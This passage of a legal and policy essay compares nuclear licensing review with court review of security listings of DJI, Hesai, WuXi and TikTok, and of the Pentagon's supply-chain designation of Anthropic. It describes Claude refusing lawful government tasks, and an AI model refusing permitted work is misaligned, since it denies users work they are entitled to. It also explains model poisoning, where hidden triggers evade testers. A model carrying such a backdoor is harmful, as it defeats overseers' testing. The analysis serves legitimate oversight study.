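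Expert review outside the hearings is shrinking too. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of scientists and engineers, has advised on reactor safety since the 1950s. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that a rule due to take effect in February 2027 limits the committee's work mainly to new or notable safety questions. The committee's chairman supports the change. According to the NRC's notice, the committee's reviews do not cover threat assessment or physical security. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* explains that since April 2026 the NRC has also stopped preparing environmental assessments for many routine decisions, including certificates for storage casks. Mothers for Peace challenged an environmental assessment and so got the NRC to study an attack.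 Objectors to these routine decisions will find that harder because they will have no assessment to challenge.

Another new rule lets companies reuse data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports opponents' objections that some of the data may be classified and that this could weaken civilian oversight. The NRC replies that it will still review every application independently. The quality of those reviews depends on the agency's staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its most experienced people.

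### How far the comparison with AI holds

A licensing board rarely has to decide from scratch what counts as safe, because engineering societies publish detailed standards and the NRC writes many of them into its rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists pending updates that would adopt newer editions of the mechanical engineers' code for pressure vessels and an electrical engineers' standard. A technical judge can then check whether a particular vessel meets the code. AI has no equivalent code for deciding whether a model is safe to release, so a similar board would have to choose the standard as well as apply it.

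Reactor engineers can also draw on decades of records about failed pumps and valves. They use these in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a chain of failures would cause an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and that each of two backup pumps fails once in every 100 attempts to start it. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses cooling about once in 10 million years:

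1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

A technical judge would ask whether one flood could disable both pumps. If the second pump fails in one of every ten cases where the first has failed, the estimated frequency is once in a million years, ten times higher than if the pumps failed independently.

This method is much less reliable for an AI model's safeguards, because an attacker who meets a refusal can try another prompt, whereas a pump fails by accident. Two filters that each stop 99% of known attacks may both miss the same new one. AI companies' safety cases also rely heavily on tests run at release, as Feakins and colleagues complain, and a new version of the model can make those tests out of date.

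The NRC can recruit from a large pool of people because universities, national laboratories and power companies have trained reactor engineers for decades. Much of what an engineer learned 20 years ago about cooling a reactor still applies. Knowledge of AI testing goes out of date quickly, and many of the people who have it work for the companies whose evidence a board would review.

Nuclear security is a closer comparison for AI misuse than nuclear safety is, because in both security and misuse opponents adapt and there are few past cases to count. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) notes that risk assessment is central to security planning under the NRC's new optional rules for advanced reactors. But in the Diablo Canyon dispute, the agency insisted that no method could establish how likely an attack was. It has long specified instead the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including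 their number, training, weapons and tactics. Inspectors can then stage a mock assault to see whether the guards stop it.

An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker, such as a biology graduate with three months and a modest budget, and test whether a model's safeguards prevent that person from getting dangerous help. A reviewer could examine the result without estimating how many such people exist. But the result would depend on the choice of attacker, which the regulator might want to keep secret. Mothers for Peace lost its case without learning which attacks the NRC had considered.

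The legal category of Safeguards Information may be easier to copy than the technical methods. It protects hazardous information without classifying it, and lets an opponent's vetted expert read it. Most sensitive AI test results are also unclassified, so a similar law could let independent scientists examine them without a full security clearance. The law would also need to give those scientists a right to a closed hearing when they find a serious problem. At Diablo Canyon, the agency whose analysis the objectors wanted to challenge also decided whether they got such a hearing.

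## DJI, Hesai and TikTok: judging technology companies on partly secret records

When a US agency restricts a technology company on security grounds, it often gives the company its reasons with passages blacked out. The Diablo Canyon objectors could similarly read the estimated dose but not the attacks it was based on. Judges can read the blacked-out passages in private, but in several prominent cases between 2024 and 2026 they relied on the public part of the record. Relying on the public record is easier to defend when the court is reviewing an act of Congress than when it is reviewing an agency's decision.

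### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the defence law for 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties. Some other departments must also refuse listed companies contracts, grants or loans. According to The Standard's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*, the Pentagon expanded the list to 188 companies in June 2026. The additions included Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models.

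The Pentagon can list a company because the Chinese military or certain state bodies own or control it. It can also list a company as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. In December 2024 Congress told the Pentagon to publish a justification for each listing. It also allowed the government to show classified evidence to a reviewing court *ex parte* and *in camera*, meaning privately and without the company present.

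### DJI and the blacked-out finding

The Pentagon listed DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, in October 2022, January 2024 and January 2025, each time without advance notice. It did give DJI a redacted copy of the internal report behind the 2025 listing.

Both sides agreed that to call DJI a contributor, the Pentagon had to find both that DJI was knowingly receiving Chinese government assistance through science and technology efforts begun by military planning bodies, and that it contributes to China's defence industry. DJI could read a good part of the reasoning about assistance, but the Pentagon had blacked out everything except the heading in the section on DJI's contribution. The Pentagon filed the full report with the court *ex parte* and *in camera*, so the judge could read it but DJI's lawyers could not.

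Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the listing in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). He examined the public evidence closely and rejected much of it. Three of the faults he found required no knowledge of drones. The Pentagon said the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned DJI, but it showed only that a state-owned fund held a stake of unknown size. It said DJI was affiliated with China's industry ministry, but its best evidence was that DJI had helped draft one safety standard for civilian drones. It also implied that DJI's new headquarters was in an industrial zone in Xi'an, but the building is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away.

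Friedman accepted the finding about assistance, which left the finding about DJI's contribution to the defence industry. He had already ruled in Hesai's case that a company makes such a contribution if its technology has substantial military application. He thought DJI's clearly did, so he decided that he did not need to read the secret pages. The public record contained evidence that armed forces, including those of Russia and Ukraine, had modified DJI drones to carry small explosives.

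### Why DJI's appeal succeeded

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected three of DJI's four arguments in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. Garcia (2026) wrote the court's opinion of 14 August.

DJI complained that the Pentagon had denied it due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, by listing it without warning. Damage to a company's reputation creates that right only if the company also loses a legal entitlement or is largely shut out of its trade. On appeal, DJI argued only that the listing had shut it out. That was hard to maintain because DJI called itself the market leader, and Garcia cited testimony that it holds 90% of the world's consumer market.

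DJI also challenged the evidence that it received state assistance. The Pentagon had relied on a news article, which reported that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers and that these centres receive cash subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that this showed only that it was eligible for the benefits. Garcia thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was taking them, partly because the article described the company's long history of seeking other subsidies. The one article and that inference were enough to meet the substantial evidence test, which is undemanding.

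DJI also objected that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said had the same status and also made products with military uses. Garcia rejected this argument, reasoning that an agency must explain why it has treated similar companies differently only after it has taken a position on each. Nothing suggested that the Pentagon had considered listing the other three.

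The successful argument concerned the blacked-out section. Under a rule named after the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. Friedman had instead used arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. Garcia pointed out that the hidden reasoning might have nothing to do with those facts. If the secret pages relied, for example, on a mistaken intelligence report that DJI had supplied parts to a missile factory, Friedman would have upheld the finding because drones are useful in war, and nobody would have checked the Pentagon's actual reason.

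The Pentagon asked the appeals judges to read the secret pages. They declined and sent the question back to Friedman, because an appeals court normally reviews what a trial judge has already considered. Friedman may now read the pages and decide whether they support the finding. He may also decide whether DJI or its lawyers can have some form of access. Garcia did not say how much access would be fair.

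Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that DJI remains on the list. Overturning the January 2025 listing might not help DJI much, because the Pentagon listed it again in June 2026 and published new reasons. These include a Chinese government award for leading manufacturers, called "Single Champion", which Congress added to the grounds for listing in 2024, and ties to the industry ministry and to an enterprise zone, which Friedman had found unproven in the earlier record. The appeals court did not decide whether the new reasons were sound.

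The court also left open whether the law requires a separate finding that a company contributes to China's defence industry, because neither side disputed the point. If a later court decides that the law does not require one, the Pentagon could list a company solely for receiving state assistance, and would not have to defend a secret finding about the company's contribution.

### Hesai's right to answer the unclassified evidence

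Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes lidar, the laser sensors that driverless cars use to map their surroundings in three dimensions. The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024. That October, while Hesai was challenging the listing in court, the Pentagon replaced it with a new one that relied on additional grounds and evidence. Hesai saw the new material only after the second listing was final.

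In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the second listing. He deferred to the Pentagon's expertise on whether lidar has substantial military uses, although he said he would not accept its view blindly. He noted that Hesai's own submissions mentioned a competitor's lidar on modified Russian or Chinese military vehicles. This was as close as any judge in the two cases came to assessing the technology, and it took no engineering knowledge. Friedman read the legal test as concerning lidar in general, so he did not have to decide how well Hesai's sensors would work on a battlefield.

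In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the appeals court decided the case on due process, without considering lidar's military value. It did so because Hesai had pointed out, as DJI's lawyers had not, that a listed company automatically loses the right to compete for certain government contracts. The court compared this with a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding sales to a named woman. The notices both shamed her and took away a legal right, so she should have had a hearing first. Hesai likewise did not have to name a contract that it hoped to win. DJI and Hesai therefore got different results on due process because their lawyers made different arguments, not because drones differ from lidar.

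Once Hesai had a protected interest, the court had to decide what procedure the Pentagon owed it. Garcia relied on earlier cases about terrorist organisations. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*, 2001), the State Department had designated two Iranian opposition groups without warning. The D.C. Circuit held that the department should have told them what it planned, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them reply, at least in writing. It could withhold the classified evidence. In 2010 the court added that letting a group submit its own evidence is not enough if the group cannot see what it has to rebut. It applied the same rule to a business in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), after the president ordered the Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon.

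The Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice could hide its links to China by creating new entities or concealing who owned them. Garcia accepted that an agency may postpone the hearing if it shows a specific danger of this kind. But Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list, so another warning seems unlikely to have helped it hide anything. The Pentagon may have a better case for giving no notice when it first lists a private company whose owners are easy to disguise.

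Friedman thought any due process violation by the Pentagon was harmless, so he had not decided whether there was one. He reasoned that Hesai had sent the Pentagon two letters of rebuttal in the spring of 2024 and could not say what further evidence it would have offered. Garcia rejected this reasoning because Hesai wrote those letters before the Pentagon added its new grounds in October, and so could not have been responding to them. As in *NCRI*, the court could not presume either that a reply would have changed the decision or that it would have made no difference.

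The ruling, which also figures in Anthropic's California case against the Pentagon, gives Hesai only limited help. As in the terrorism cases, the court left the listing in place while the Pentagon provides the missing procedure. The right the court recognised covers only unclassified material, so it would not have given DJI the blacked-out section of its report if that section was classified.

### The mistake that WuXi could have corrected

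A ruling from earlier in August shows how much a chance to reply can matter. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. In a one-sentence justification, the Pentagon asserted indirect state ownership and indirect links to the Chinese army and a defence science agency. WuXi had met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025 and denied any such ties. It saw the internal report behind the listing only after it sued.

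In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared that report with the sources it cited. The Pentagon had concluded that a state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, when in fact WuXi's shares made up 5.32% of the fund. Boasberg called the Pentagon's conclusion "flat-out wrong". He explained that a household that puts 5% of its savings into a company's shares does not own 5% of the company. WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It put the fund's real holding at about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

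The other grounds came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon said that WuXi had obtained approval to run studies with universities under the defence science agency and with an army hospital. Most of the applicants in the table were drug companies, and WuXi or its subsidiaries appeared only as a "third-party laboratory". Boasberg remarked that the Pentagon's logic would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, because it was listed as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities.

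Boasberg ordered the Pentagon not to enforce the listing while the case continued. He could rule quickly because the Pentagon had not identified any classified intelligence that might fill the gaps in its evidence. He contrasted the case with an earlier sanctions dispute, in which a court had been reluctant to intervene at the same early stage partly because the government's reasons might lie in a dense classified record. An agency with weak public evidence may therefore do better early in a case if it also has secret evidence, whether or not the secret evidence is strong.

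WuXi could have pointed out the mistake about the fund as soon as it saw the Pentagon's source. But customers cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors within weeks of the listing. This supports the appeals court's view of harmless error, because WuXi could not have known it needed to explain a fund's portfolio until it read the report.

The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November, but Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) notes that the Pentagon kept the option of relisting it. The Chinese state-run Global Times' *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* quotes an analyst who treats the case as proof that the security label was a pretext. Boasberg found only that the Pentagon had failed to connect its evidence to its conclusion, as National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains, so the Pentagon can try again with a corrected record.

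### TikTok and a law that needed no secret evidence

The TikTok litigation challenged a law rather than an agency's finding. In April 2024 Congress gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell it, or American companies would be barred from distributing or hosting it. TikTok and a group of its users argued that this violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The government defended the law with sworn statements from security officials, and gave the court a classified version of those statements that TikTok's lawyers could not read.

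The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did so unanimously on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. Both courts said they had relied only on the public record. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. It held that keeping the personal data of about 170 million American users away from the Chinese government was such an interest.

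The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app, but publicly admitted it had no specific intelligence of China doing so in the United States. The D.C. Circuit still accepted the argument because ByteDance had complied with Chinese censorship demands elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the law on the data argument alone, concluding that Congress would have passed it for that reason.

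The case did raise the technical question of whether outsiders could check TikTok's code. TikTok had offered to store American data with the US company Oracle, which would also inspect the code. Officials replied that the code was too large and changed too often for anyone to inspect reliably. The courts deferred to the officials' judgment that the arrangement would not work, without examining the code or hearing from opposing engineers. TikTok had at least been able to read and dispute that judgment.

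### When a judge should read the secret pages

Deciding such cases in public may leave the real reason untested. Some members of Congress said that classified briefings had persuaded them to act against TikTok, but no court tested whether those briefings were alarmist. President Trump then put off enforcing the law for the rest of 2025, which suggests that he, at least, did not think the danger was urgent. A judge who had read the secret statements could have checked whether they supported what officials were saying in public.

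Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the main reply in a separate opinion in the TikTok case, saying he was glad that the Court had not considered the classified evidence, because the government had kept it from TikTok and its lawyers. Lord Kerr had warned in *Al Rawi* that evidence withheld from one side can mislead a judge. If the Pentagon's mistake about WuXi's ownership had been in a classified annex, a judge might have accepted the 5.32% figure without seeing the web page it came from.

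This reply is stronger for TikTok than for DJI. Congress does not have to give reasons when it passes a law, so a court can uphold the law if the public evidence justifies it. But under the *Chenery* rule, a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. If the Pentagon redacts its only reason for a necessary finding, a judge cannot uphold that finding without reading the redacted text. Under Friedman's approach in the DJI case, the company could not answer the Pentagon's reason and no judge checked it.

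If Friedman read the pages in private, he could assess them, but DJI still could not respond to them. To let it respond, he could allow DJI's lawyers to see the material under a confidentiality order or after they obtain clearances, or require a summary that DJI itself could answer. American courts have no regular equivalent of Britain's special advocates for a case like this.

The next dispute of this kind may involve an AI developer. Alibaba is still contesting its place on the Pentagon's list, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Suppose the Pentagon listed an AI company because a classified test had shown that its model could plan cyberattacks. A judge could uphold the listing without opening the file, just by saying that advanced AI has military uses. But that reasoning would apply to almost any capable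 model, and it would leave open whether the test was done competently. A judge who did open the file would have to understand the test, whereas the judges in the DJI and Hesai appeals never had to understand a test of a drone or a lidar sensor.

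## Anthropic and the Pentagon: two courts, two answers

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American AI developer, a risk to its supply chain. Two federal courts reviewed the decision and disagreed. Judge Rita Lin, a trial judge in California, ruled against the Pentagon on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for it, two to one, on 25 September. Secrecy mattered less than it had for DJI, because the government publicly filed its whole record in the California case. The dispute is therefore a good test of how judges without technical training handle claims about AI when they can read the evidence.

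### The quarrel over two contract terms

Lin recounts the background in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon was untroubled by these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

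That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply essential goods, to get Claude without the restrictions.

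Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban.

### Two laws and two routes to court

On 3 March Hegseth made two formal designations under different laws. One of them, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers national security systems, such as those that control weapons. Congress wrote it in 2010, fearing that suppliers might slip counterfeit or malicious code into military equipment. Its definition of a supply-chain risk requires "an adversary" who might sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it "or otherwise subvert" it.

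The other law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that its definition covers "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The definition doesn't mention an adversary, and its list of verbs ends with "manipulate" where section 3252 has "subvert".

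Under both laws Hegseth had to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Section 3252 also required him to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered, and a Pentagon regulation calls for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Under the 2018 Act he also found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action.

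Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). No trial judge reviews the evidence first, and the government may show the appeals judges classified material in private. Anthropic filed that petition on 9 March and sued in California the same day over the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. Lin therefore reviewed a much wider set of actions than the D.C. Circuit, including a ban on work with non-defence agencies.

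### The four-page memo

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. Her August ruling came on summary judgment, which lets a US court decide without a trial when the important facts are not genuinely in dispute. Before the hearing, she sent both sides five written questions, according to Lawfare.

The Pentagon's whole explanation was a four-page memo dated 2 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating the contract with Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways to get into a system or control it). He added that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, talked to the press and questioned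 the use of Claude in an operation.

Lin searched the administrative record for an explanation of how a company could reach a model running on somebody else's computers, and found nothing about the technical means, even in general terms. Anthropic supplied a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work, who explained that Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and after that cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. A deployed model does not change as people use it. To alter it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone may use it.

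The government did not rebut any of this. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next statement, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin could notice the change by comparing the two statements, without any knowledge of AI.

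She did need to understand what a static model is, and Ramasamy's explanation was clear enough for a careful layperson. Michael also warned in his memo of "drift", in which Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Ramasamy's explanation dealt with that concern, but a technical adviser might have added that engineers also use the word when a static model performs worse because the world has changed. This would not have helped the Pentagon, since every supplier's model has the same weakness.

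Ramasamy works for Anthropic, and Lin had no independent expert to check his account. She relied on the Pentagon's failure to contradict it, which is how American courts normally settle technical facts. This method can fail when the party that doesn't respond cannot afford an expert. The Pentagon was in a much stronger position because it had its own engineers, contractors who ran Claude every day, and the model itself to examine. It had also begun auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious intrusions, and did not tell Lin that the audit had found any.

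The administrative record contained nothing about how Claude works, so Lin went outside it and admitted Ramasamy's statement as background, using an exception for material that helps a court follow the agency's analysis. The government had little basis to object to the content, since its own brief cited his description of the testing. Lin added that she would have reached the same result under section 3252 without the statement.

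### Could a sabotaged model pass the tests?

By the summer, the government's remaining technical argument was "model poisoning", the idea that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a new version of Claude before delivering it. This is a more serious worry than the backdoor claim because a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or date triggers different behavior. Testers who don't know the trigger could try thousands of ordinary prompts without setting it off.

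Lin did not decide whether the Pentagon's tests would catch such a model, but she noted that the government had offered no evidence that they would fail. The Pentagon also controls when it installs a new version, so the danger was not urgent enough to require acting before hearing from Anthropic. And the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the difficulty of inspecting AI models could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out one supplier.

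The government's remaining argument was about trust. Its lawyers said that Anthropic's public criticism and its questions about the military's use of Claude raised a risk that the company might turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that a company that had openly refused a contract term would start secretly damaging its own product. The government also argued, echoing the Supreme Court's language in the nuclear waste case, that predictions about supply-chain risk deserved the most deferential review. Lin answered that even maximum deference could not make up for the lack of a basis for the prediction.

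None of this reasoning required expertise in AI. Lin would have needed it if the Pentagon had filed, for example, an engineer's report showing that its tests miss hidden triggers. She would have had to weigh that report against Anthropic's evidence, and might have appointed her own expert. But a report showing that a supplier could plant a trigger undetected could not have shown that Anthropic was more likely to do so than the companies the Pentagon continued to use.

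### Missing steps and doubtful motives

The procedural failures were easier to establish. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measures were available. The record contained no discussion of any, even though Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and left out the discussion that section 3252 requires. Michael had also written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon replied that Michael's office now had the relevant expertise. That office may well know more about language models than the intelligence office does, but Michael was negotiating with Anthropic while he assessed it.

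Lin did not treat these errors as harmless. Following the *Hesai* ruling of nine days earlier, she wrote that a court cannot presume a proper process would have led to the same result. She also relied on *Hesai* to hold that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. The mistaken claim about access to deployed models supported her point, because Anthropic could have corrected it with a few pages of explanation.

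She also concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext, and much of her evidence was the timing of events. Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February, Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and the formal designation came a day later. No agency had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before that week. On 4 March, two days after calling the company hostile, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, White House officials were discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

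Two of Michael's accusations also looked weaker on inspection. He had written that Anthropic demanded an approval role in operational decisions. In a later statement, he traced this to a December meeting where the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander might reasonably dislike having to make that call, but the requirement is much narrower than a general veto. The other accusation, that Anthropic had questioned an operation, referred to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. The record contains no account of what worried the executive, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

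Lin compared all this with the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The memo described the company as behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in his announcement Hegseth had accused it of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

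Some of this evidence is less conclusive than she made it sound. Neither the threat to use the Defense Production Act nor the talks about Mythos proves that the concern was invented, because an official can believe that a product is indispensable and that its maker is unreliable. The threat and the talks fit badly with a fear of secret sabotage, since an official who suspected sabotage would not want more of the company's software. They fit better with a fear that Claude would openly refuse a lawful task, which would give an official good reason to keep negotiating for a contract without restrictions.

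Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agrees with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review. His main criticism is that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

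Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier for any such reason, and her order does not require it to buy Claude. She objected to the label and the bans. Section 3252 also fits Thayer's argument poorly, because a company that states its restrictions in a contract is not an adversary subverting a system. The argument had a better chance under the 2018 Act.

### The refusal of a stay in April

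Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit in March to suspend its exclusion under the 2018 Act until the court ruled. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They decided that the problem of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war outweighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

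This order did not settle whether the exclusion was lawful. A court deciding whether to suspend a measure weighs the harm of waiting, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. But their comparison already favoured the government, because they weighed a company's revenue against a war and left out the possibility that the exclusion did nothing for the military.

At the hearing on 19 May, the judges divided much as they later did in the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas also told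 Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered which version of Claude they discussed, because AI would be totally different in three months.

The majority is right that developers cannot fully predict what a large model will do or explain why it did it, and that new versions arrive quickly. But both points are equally true of the models that the Pentagon kept using. To justify excluding Anthropic alone, the government needed a reason specific to Anthropic, and the majority found that reason in the restrictions.

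### What "otherwise manipulate" means

Katsas wrote the September opinion, reported at 192 F.4th 537, and Rao joined it. The main question was whether Anthropic's conduct met the 2018 Act's definition. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so Congress must have meant hostile acts. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and says so openly.

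Katsas rejected that argument, reasoning that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive and that the Act covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it deliberately trains Claude not to do certain things. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling such manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions".

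The contrast with section 3252 is good support for his reading. That section's definition required an adversary and subversion, but eight years later Congress chose "any person" and "manipulate" for the newer law. Courts usually assume that such a change in wording is meant to change the meaning. The difference also makes the two rulings consistent on this point, since Lin was interpreting the narrower law.

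The broader definition may cover too much. An accounting program that will not let users delete its audit log also has a function its maker deliberately restricted. If that counts as manipulation, nearly every software company meets the definition. The secretary would then be limited only by the need to find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. Courts defer most on such predictions and judgements about security, so a broad reading shifts most of the decision from a question judges answer themselves to questions they largely leave to the Pentagon.

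Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats. This is a dispute about interpreting a statute, and judges need no technical help with most of it. But an engineer could have helped with the word "manipulate", which suggests that Claude has a normal way of working and that Anthropic then interferes with it. During the same later stages of training, developers teach a model both to be useful and to refuse some requests, so there may be no finished, unrestricted product to interfere with. The majority could fairly reply that Anthropic still chooses what to train Claude to refuse.

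### The evidence that Katsas called ample

Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports three facts behind the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support". Anthropic had refused to relax its two contract terms. The restrictions it builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. And the company and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState.

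The majority inferred from these facts that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions that the Pentagon thought the contract allowed, as Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. This fear is more modest than the one in Michael's memo because it doesn't require anyone to break into a running system or hide anything. The next version of Claude might decline more requests than the last, and soldiers might discover this at a bad moment.

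The refusals are the most technical part of this evidence. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says that the record in Washington described Claude declining requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. An AI specialist would ask which version of Claude had declined them. According to the California record, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals by a model meant for the general public are weak evidence of how Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for national security work, behaves.

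The specialist would also want to know how often Claude Gov refuses lawful requests, and whether the refusals are deliberate or mistakes. A model that declines to summarise an intercepted threat because the text is violent has probably made a mistake, and its developer can usually reduce such errors with further training. Testers could measure the refusal rate by giving each supplier's model the same few hundred realistic tasks. If Claude and its rivals each refused 1%, the refusals would be a poor reason to exclude only Claude, though any commander could reasonably avoid it if it refused 20%.

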